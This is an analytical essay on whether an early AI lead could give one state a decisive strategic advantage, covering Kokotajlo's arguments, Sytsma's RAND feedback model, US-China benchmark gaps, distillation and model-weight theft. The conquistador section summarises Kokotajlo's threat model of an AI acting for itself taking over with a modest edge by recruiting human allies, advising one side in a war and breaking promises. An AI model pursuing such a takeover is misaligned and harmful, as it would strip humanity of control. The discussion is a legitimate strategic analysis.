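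This works only if the leader can keep its secrets and pay its bills without selling its best technology. Kokotajlo thought a project could do both for several years, because AI companies already ran at large losses and he expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but he thought secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from a single project. To the objection that other projects could form a coalition to share research, he replied that it would be hard to hold together and that, if it succeeded, the coalition itself could be the project with the decisive advantage.

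Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time. If two projects each accelerate through their own research, the gap in discoveries grows while the gap in time stays the same. But if most of the acceleration comes from published research, which helps both projects at once, the follower reaches the leader's earlier position sooner and the gap in time shrinks. A lead of 100 discoveries lasts a year if the follower gains 100 discoveries a year, but only about five weeks if it gains 1,000.

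In the worked example, the leader automates its research with its own AI, so the follower has to wait 4 months for the same speed-up. If both states got the speed-up on the same day, perhaps because a company sold automated researchers to anyone, the gap would stay at 1.6 times and the lead would shrink from 4 months to 1. A decisive gap is therefore much more likely if the leader can keep the speed-up to itself.

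A leader may not be able to keep its lead. In a short forum post, Parker Whitfill argues that if a company builds a series of models, each of which helps to train the next, a fast follower could use the latest one to train its successor. The follower would then be ahead without having paid for the earlier models. The leader could prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up the income from selling it. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* proposes a framework for the wider dispute over whether early leads tend to erode or reinforce themselves.

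Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 4 months to 3 years would probably be enough in such a takeoff, and that leads of this size are fairly common, but he no longer believes that a leader could easily maintain one. He makes an exception for a very concentrated takeoff. He thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to be doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

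Kokotajlo's mistake matters less for a large state than for a company, because a state whose laboratories do much of the world's research depends less on what others publish. Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had used, agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up.

### One step behind or many steps behind

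The lead a state needs also depends on how good its rivals' AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI capability divided into levels, with today's best AI at level 1. People who favour racing seem to assume that AI at some level N gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even a rival at level N − 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. If so, a state with superintelligence might overwhelm rivals that had only today's AI, but not a rival whose AI was one level behind.

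If each doubling in the worked example counts as one level, then after both states have automated AI research, a 4-month lead equals fewer than three levels and a 24-month lead equals sixteen. The 24-month lead is about the distance between levels 15 and 30, and the 4-month lead is far smaller.

In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation about rival AI systems, Wu (2022) argues that dominance depends on the gap between competitors and that there may be no absolute level of capability that confers it. Wu points out that the United States had nuclear weapons first but was not far enough ahead of the Soviet Union to dominate it. Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead in AI, but warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

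The argument does not rule out thresholds. A codebreaker who has found most of a cipher machine's settings may be unable to read any messages until he finds the rest. Similarly, one step might be enough if the leader's AI could break into nearly every important network and the follower's AI could neither find the flaws nor repair them. Believers in a decisive threshold have to show that such a capability exists and would work against a whole state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that one step would be enough soon, partly because military strength may still depend mainly on large numbers of important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

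### Gorillas, children and conquistadors

People often explain the power of superintelligence by comparing humans with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans do with their forests. The human brain is only about three times the size of a gorilla's, so a modest biological difference has had enormous consequences.

Humans have power over gorillas because of the knowledge and equipment that many generations have accumulated. A lone human without tools would lose a fight with a gorilla. Gorillas cannot read our books, copy our rifles or form an alliance with a rival group of humans, but a state that is behind in AI can do the equivalent of all three. The comparison between humans and gorillas may fit a contest between superintelligence and a humanity without it, but it fits much less well when the state that is behind has its own advanced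 AI.

An adult can usually trick a five-year-old, but adults also control the house, the money and the food. A better test of how much intelligence alone matters would be an adult against a five-year-old who had an army and nuclear weapons. In that case, the adult would be wise to negotiate.

The Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century are more informative because both sides were organised human societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro then overthrew the Inca empire with an even smaller force. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk that recaps his earlier posts, Kokotajlo uses these cases against what he considers a simplistic model of military takeover. He argues in the posts that a group does not need more power than everyone else combined to conquer them.

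Kokotajlo thinks steel, guns and horses gave the Spaniards a real but limited advantage, and he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience of conquest and their opponents had never faced conquerors from overseas. They captured rulers, recruited their enemies' enemies and judged well when they could break a promise. He concludes that an AI might take over with a similarly modest advantage, though he is mainly concerned with an AI that acts for itself rather than for a state.

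The most common objection is that smallpox and other diseases from Europe account for much of the Spaniards' success. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease had cut the strength of these empires by 90 percent, the Spaniards would still have faced far larger forces. He adds that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean without a similar advantage from disease. But an epidemic can weaken a society out of proportion to the number of deaths, because it kills rulers and commanders and breaks up the chain of command. In Peru, disease also helped start a civil war over the succession shortly before Pizarro arrived. After reading several histories, Kokotajlo said his overall opinion had not changed.

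Local allies are a bigger problem for the analogy. By Kokotajlo's own account, they made up about 98 percent of Cortés's army, so a large Mexican coalition defeated the Aztecs and the Spaniards ended up in charge of that coalition. Kokotajlo argued in Grace's reading group that an AI would also have human allies, and that it might advise one side in a war and end up in control. That reply is reasonable, but it means the conquests are evidence of what a small advantage can do when the opponent is already divided. A leading state could not count on its main rival being divided.

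The technological gap may also have been wider than Kokotajlo allows, since neither empire had iron weapons, guns or cavalry. The defenders had little time to learn. By 1536 Inca forces were destroying Spanish columns in mountain passes, but the Spaniards already held the capital, Cuzco. Japan had more time after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. It stayed independent, bought Western machines, hired Western advisers, and defeated Russia in 1905.

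### What more intelligence cannot buy quickly

In some contests, extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. A superintelligence could only draw with a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. Chess leaves far more room for skill, and the best programs beat every human from an equal start, but a grandmaster who began a slow game with an extra queen should still win. Real wars are much more complicated than chess, so a superintelligence would have more ways to use its advantage, but the two sides seldom start with equal forces.

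Experimental data can be slow to collect however clever the researchers are. A study of whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years takes five years. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments, because it would choose them better and learn more from each. AlphaFold, an AI system made by Google DeepMind, can predict the shape of many proteins in minutes or hours, while laboratory work on a single protein could take years. But it learned from a large public collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades building. Better reasoning can get much more out of existing data, but it helps least in new fields, where there is little data.

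Physical production causes a similar delay, even in Binder's optimistic model of an automated economy. The leader could avoid it by improving the software of its current weapons or hacking its rival's weapons, but the size of its advantage would then depend on the forces both sides already had.

Other events are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every D days, the forecast remains useful for roughly

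T = D × log₂(E / e)

days, where e is the error in the first measurements and E is the largest error the user can accept. Suppose errors double every two days. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only two days, and measurements a thousand times more accurate extend it by about twenty. A superintelligence could build a better model and choose better places for the instruments, but it would still need the measurements. Battles and political crises may be similarly sensitive to small accidents, though nobody knows how sensitive.

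The leading state may not need long-range forecasts, however. A pilot cannot predict every gust of wind but can land the plane by repeatedly correcting its course. An AI that reacted faster and corrected its mistakes sooner could win many encounters without foreseeing how they would go. This helps most where events give quick feedback, as in a dogfight or a cyberattack, and less in a disarming strike on a nuclear power, which the attacker may get only one chance to carry out.

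Opponents also adapt, sometimes without knowing what they are adapting to. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines, and British codebreakers could not read most of that traffic for about ten months. Wu argues that a leader needs time to turn a breakthrough into control, during which rivals can find a defence. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, for example, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in 1945. Wu adds that a rival needs only to block the leader's attempt to dominate, which usually takes less time than achieving domination.

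A superintelligence could adapt too, possibly faster than its opponent. It could also hide its best methods until it was ready to use them all at once. A state with no comparable AI could then have no time to work out what was happening. A follower whose AI was only slightly worse would have a better chance of detecting the attack and responding, especially if its commanders had standing orders for such an attack.

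## Does an early lead grow or fade?

Many scholars expect AI to spread from country to country as steam power and the atomic bomb did, because rivals can copy the leader, hire its people and invest. Others think a lead in AI could grow over time, because better AI brings in more income, more experience from use and faster research, all of which help to produce still better AI. If they are right, a state a year behind today could fall further behind every year, even if it tries hard to catch up.

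### Inventing and adopting

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a theory of how general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, change the balance between great powers. In an interview with The Wire China, he says such a technology has three features: it keeps improving, it has uses in many sectors, and it has its full effect only once other technologies have changed to fit it. For example, a factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until he put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor.

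Because these adjustments take so long, Ding thinks that spreading a breakthrough through the whole economy matters more than making it. Spreading it depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant ones. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but in Ding's account the United States overtook Britain because it was better at spreading machine tools and the skills to use them.

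In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) warned that judging a country by its inventions can mislead people about its prospects for growth. He thinks the United States is better than China at spreading new technology. A lead in invention may fade quickly, but his theory does not predict that all countries end up level, because a lead in adoption can last for decades and make a country richer and more productive than its rivals.

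Ding limits the scope of his argument. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that his book is about how new technology made Britain the economic leader, assuming technology was the main cause, and is not a full explanation of why Britain became a great power. He also told the Senate committee that his testimony had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A state that used AI to disable its rival's forces within months would not need to spread AI through its economy first, and the history of industrial revolutions is little guide to whether that is possible.

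### Electricity and military power

Political scientists disagree about how general-purpose technologies affect the military balance. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. He expects that if military algorithms remain similar to commercial ones, they will spread quickly to armed forces around the world, which could narrow the gap between the United States and China. He adds that the cost of computing might limit the most advanced systems to the richest countries.

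In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that the gap need not narrow, because buying a technology is much easier than making full use of it. Decades after the invention of the personal computer, the United States still had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan. To use a general-purpose technology widely, an army needs engineers, equipment and infrastructure from civilian industry, so a country with a stronger civilian base can stay ahead.

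One test case is the spread of electricity through armed forces from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. Armies and navies slowly adopted searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns, not the electric death rays that writers at the time expected. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority on board. The US Army also struggled to keep its electricians. It paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when civilian employers paid about $100 for similar skills.

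The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. The Russian military tried hard to electrify by training scientists, paying for research and subsidising domestic firms. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when the First World War cut off imports, its industry could not make the missing transformers and measuring instruments. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

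Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference without any theory about electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. Russia did much better with submarines. It launched the world's first submarine minelayer, and its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant vessels in the Baltic, while British submarines there sank 15.

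The submarine comparison makes the explanation more convincing, but the evidence still comes from one pair of countries and one control technology. The Russian defeat at Tannenberg also had other causes, including poor coordination between the Russian generals. And Germany lost the war despite having one of the best electrical industries in the world. The study is good evidence that a lead in a general-purpose technology can last, but it does not suggest that such a lead lets one state dominate the rest.

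If AI follows the same timeline as electricity, counting from the breakthroughs in deep learning in the early 2010s, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe caution that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as the autonomy of some systems. Their examples suggest that strong AI could shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled workers, such as electricians, more easily than delays caused by people unwilling to give up authority, such as admirals. Their timeline may therefore be reasonable for AI that still needs many skilled people around it, but too slow for AGI.

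### A sceptic of the decisive advantage

The writer Dan Wang (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in his *2025 letter*. He describes himself as "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage". He argues that Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but not by years, so a Chinese laboratory would probably build superintelligence soon after an American one did. He doubts that the United States could keep its monopoly any better than it kept its monopoly on the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were decisive immediately.

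Wang also thinks several American strengths could erode. Many of the world's AI researchers studied at Chinese universities, and some who now work in the United States may go home. China's electricity generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024. China is also the world's main manufacturer, so it could use AI to make more drones and munitions, while Americans might use it to prepare presentations and lawsuits.

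He would therefore rather talk about "winning the AI future" than about winning a race. For the United States, this would mean building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI. He points out that belief in a decisive advantage makes long-term costs look unimportant. If American chip controls push China to develop its own chips, that hardly matters if the contest ends within a few years, but it matters a lot if the contest lasts for decades.

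According to the Lowy Institute's *Is the Development of AI Really a 'Race'?* (2026), the comparison with the bomb only partly supports Wang. It mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. Wang gives good reasons to expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to be short, but his qualification "unless the DSA is decisive immediately" leaves open what a state could do in that time.

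### How a lead could feed on itself

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, has built a mathematical model of how a "decisive economic advantage" could arise. In the model, feedback between AI capability, AI use and investment keeps widening the leader's advantage until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. This advantage is purely economic, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would become military or political dominance.

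He imagines two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work the leader gets out of AI across its economy. The hardware gap, h, is the leader's advantage in chips, data centres and energy to run AI. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are level and a gap of 0.5 means the leader is about 65 percent ahead.

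The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. At its largest, a 24-month head start puts the leader about seven times ahead. What happens afterwards depends mainly on six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if the follower catches up by copying, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's own research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
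| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income leads to extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

When hardware is plentiful ("slack"), the two important equations are

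yearly change in x = λx × x + β × z

yearly change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

If both λx and λz are negative, each gap would close by itself. With λx at −0.14, for example, half the technology gap would disappear in about five years. But each gap also feeds the other, and both of them widen if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between use and improvement. The right side is the strength of catching up.

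In one of Sytsma's examples, the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, and λx and λz are both −0.2. Suppose the deployment gap is 0.1 and the technology gap is 0.45. The deployment gap adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 a year to the technology gap, and catching up removes 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, so the technology gap holds steady at first. But the technology gap adds 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.4, a year to the deployment gap, while catching up removes only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The deployment gap therefore grows, which widens the technology gap in turn. The formula predicts this because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

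In the "scaling wall" example, use and improvement barely help each other. A deployment gap of 0.1 can sustain a technology gap of only 0.02. That technology gap adds 0.002 a year to the deployment gap, while catching up removes 0.025. Both gaps close because the product of the rates at which each gap widens the other (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005) is less than the product of the catch-up rates (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625).

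Hardware can also be scarce ("binding"). The leader can then use only as much AI as it has the chips and power to run, so the loop has to go through income. Better technology raises income, income pays for hardware, and hardware allows more AI to run, which improves the technology. If investment responds quickly, the gap now widens when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Putting the numbers from three of Sytsma's examples into both formulas shows how much hardware can matter:

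| Example | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |

In the "stable gap" example, a shortage of chips and power slows both blocs, which keeps the follower from falling further behind. If hardware became plentiful, the gap would start to widen.

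Sytsma also compares economies in which ordinary capital, such as factories and equipment, adjusts quickly to higher productivity with those in which it adjusts slowly. If capital adjusts quickly, a lead in technology and deployment becomes an equal lead in income almost at once. If it adjusts slowly, only about 70 percent of the logarithmic gap appears in income at first, and the rest follows as the leader invests. When hardware is plentiful, slow adjustment only delays the growth of the income gap.

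### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, 500 for every combination of head start and capital speed. He paid special attention to runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A leader that started with the same income as the follower would have to grow about 26 percent a year faster for 20 years to reach that ratio. If it then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output.

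| Head start | Gap closes (fast / slow capital) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (fast / slow capital) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

On average, the gap widened in 79 percent of runs and reached 100-fold in 51 percent. The 28 percent in which it widened but stayed below 100-fold also count as decisive economic advantages by Sytsma's definition, because the feedback was driving the blocs' incomes apart. But the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, which is far too small a lead to dominate a rival.

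In the model, a longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. This follows from the formulas, which include the strength of the feedback but not the size of the initial lead. If the model is roughly right, governments should worry less about a six-month gap than about whether the feedback is strong enough to widen it.

Nearly all the extreme gaps involved an intelligence explosion, though one isn't strictly necessary. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, meaning that better AI directly helped the leader pull further ahead. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Another 80 runs got there through the feedback loop between income and hardware, which was slower. Only two did so through the feedback loop between use and improvement alone, because growing use of AI usually ran into a hardware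 shortage first.

### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma then let the follower respond when the leader's income reached five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and limit its supply of chips and other hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, with measures such as technical standards and restrictions on government purchases. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

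| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped most in runs with an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of the extreme gaps if the follower acted early, compared with 11.5 percent if it waited for the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but this doesn't fit the runs without an explosion. There, tripling the strength of denial raised its success rate from 30 to 93 percent, and strong denial worked almost as well when it came somewhat later. These figures come from only about 80 runs.

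The poor results against an intelligence explosion depend partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Even strong denial reduces λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.5. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would do far better, though nobody knows what such a policy would be. The follower would also need to control something the leader could not easily replace, such as a vital part of the chip supply. Recent export controls have mostly come from the country that was ahead.

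### What the model can show

The 79 percent figure depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so it is not the probability that an AI lead will grow. A positive λx makes the gap widen whatever the other numbers are, and Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 62 percent of the runs were certain to diverge. A little over two in five of the remaining runs also diverged. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only about 58 percent of all runs would have diverged.

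Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 from a chain of estimates and guesses. He starts from evidence that improvements in AI software have recently been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months, and supposes that automated research would make this progress four times faster. He then assumes that half of this progress would matter for overall technology and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a lasting gap between the blocs. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough to sustain its own acceleration, which suggests that λx is below zero for now.

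The ranges for β and ρ also make divergence more likely. Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1 because he had no evidence to narrow them down. Their product averages 0.25, but when λx is negative, λxλz cannot exceed 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11. With plentiful hardware, most random draws therefore produce a growing gap even if the technology spreads to the follower.

The extreme results depend heavily on the form of the equations. Once feedback takes over, the ratio between the blocs keeps being squared, so a leader that is 1.5 times ahead is soon 2.25 times ahead, then about 5, 26 and 657 times. This is probably why lowering the threshold from 100-fold to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of extreme runs. In reality, a larger gap might give the follower more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, fewer leads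 would widen, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite size.

He also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so no task that only people can do slows the leader down. In a version where people remain necessary, he finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but that the feedback is weaker until AI does most of the work. The model leaves out alliances, military responses and most trade. It also leaves out loss of control, though a leader that deployed AI throughout its economy as fast as possible would presumably be the first to suffer from it.

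The model is more useful for showing what to measure. Researchers could try to estimate how much companies improve their AI by deploying it, how quickly better models lead to wider use, and how much of the resulting income goes into new data centres. Evidence on any of these would be more informative than further simulations with guessed values.

It also shows that Ding's theory is compatible with a self-reinforcing lead. Sytsma's leader never starts out behind in technology, deployment or hardware, but Wang describes a contest in which the United States has better models and China has more electricity and factories. Suppose one bloc's AI is 35 percent better, but the other gets 65 percent more work out of AI. In the flywheel example with plentiful hardware, the two kinds of lead count equally, so the bloc with the worse AI would pull ahead.

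## How large is the gap between states now, and what narrows it?

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months on most broad tests. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so anyone can download and run them. The best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

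*Open-weight models* collects measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, many of which use the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking skills of two Chinese models with those of closed models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model in five fields.

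| Measured by | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
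| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the measurements differ

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published results that put V4 Pro about two months behind the best American models. CAISI put it eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included private tests, which developers cannot easily train for. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 100, but a test that both models have nearly mastered cannot show much of a gap. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

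To combine its tests, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. On a chess-style scale, V4 Pro came out at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

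A model can also trail by only a few months and still be much less capable. Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

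Epoch AI's figures have the same feature. The four-month lag in May came with a gap of eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The mismatch is probably because progress comes in jumps. A follower can match a four-month-old model just as the leader releases a much better one.

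Gaps expressed as percentages are harder to interpret than gaps expressed in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The firm compared scores on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But the DeepSeek model also lost about 14 percent more points than Anthropic's. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores have been rising.

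The widest disagreement was about Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after beating the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

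A week after the release, the British and American evaluators published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), whose results were very different from the coding scores. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. The evaluators also tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the flaws. These results do not contradict the coding scores, since hacking and coding are different skills, but a state that hoped to disable a rival's forces would care much more about hacking.

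Even within hacking, the lag depends on the test. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and says they cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The gap appears to have widened during the autumn. In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of the difference comes from a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index. The article says the lag could grow to nine months.

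### Chips, money, electricity, people and robots

The United States leads in chips and investment, and China leads in electricity and robots. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models. China would need about 25 of the Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's on this measure. It would also need more electricity to run them and more networking equipment to connect them.

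The investment gap is also large. Stanford University's AI Index counted about $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024 and about $9 billion in China. Those figures leave out government money and what large companies spend from their own budgets, so they probably understate China's spending, but not by enough to put China ahead.

Wang counts China's abundant electricity among its strengths. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that this electricity matters little while advanced chips are the main constraint, because cheap power lets China run less efficient chips but does not make up for the chips it lacks. Both can be right if the contest lasts long enough for China to make its own chips in large numbers.

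Chinese researchers contribute to AI in both the United States and China. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Qian estimates that more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States are Chinese. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, which Qian treats as a weakness, but it has stayed within months of the leaders despite also having fewer chips.

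China has a large head start on the robot factories in Binder's forecast. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. Adoption is more disputed. Ding gives the United States the edge, while Wang points to China's factories.

### How followers catch up

Published research reaches every laboratory at once, and researchers who change jobs take unpublished ideas with them. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned to China from the United States. One person can save a laboratory months of failed experiments by sharing which approach worked, but someone who leaves today won't know about next year's discoveries.

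Open weights help other countries more than they help China catch up with the United States, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. A government with no serious AI laboratory can download a Chinese model and be a few months behind the best American one, at least in software. It can also run that model cheaply. AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of similar ability, on hacking tasks that both models always solved.

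Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models.

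In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes two stages of training. Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and needs enormous computing power. Post-training refines how the model does particular tasks, and another model's answers are most useful at this stage. A laboratory that distils, or trains on those answers, therefore still needs chips for its next flagship model.

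Distillation also lets a follower copy only what the leader's model will output. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 does worse at hacking than at other tasks. That is plausible because safeguards on the public versions of American models would leave a follower few examples of advanced attacks to copy. A follower that relied only on distillation would stay behind, since it could not start copying a model until the leader had released it.

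American companies have become better at blocking distillation. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans told Reuters that such safeguards had helped delay its GLM-5.5 model, according to The Business Times. Another source said that Moonshot had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy. If so, one company's defences won't protect the American lead unless other American companies have comparable ones.

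### Stealing the weights

A rival that stole the weights would have the whole model, including abilities that are blocked in the public version. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights defined five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a laboratory could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
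| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, with up to $10 million |
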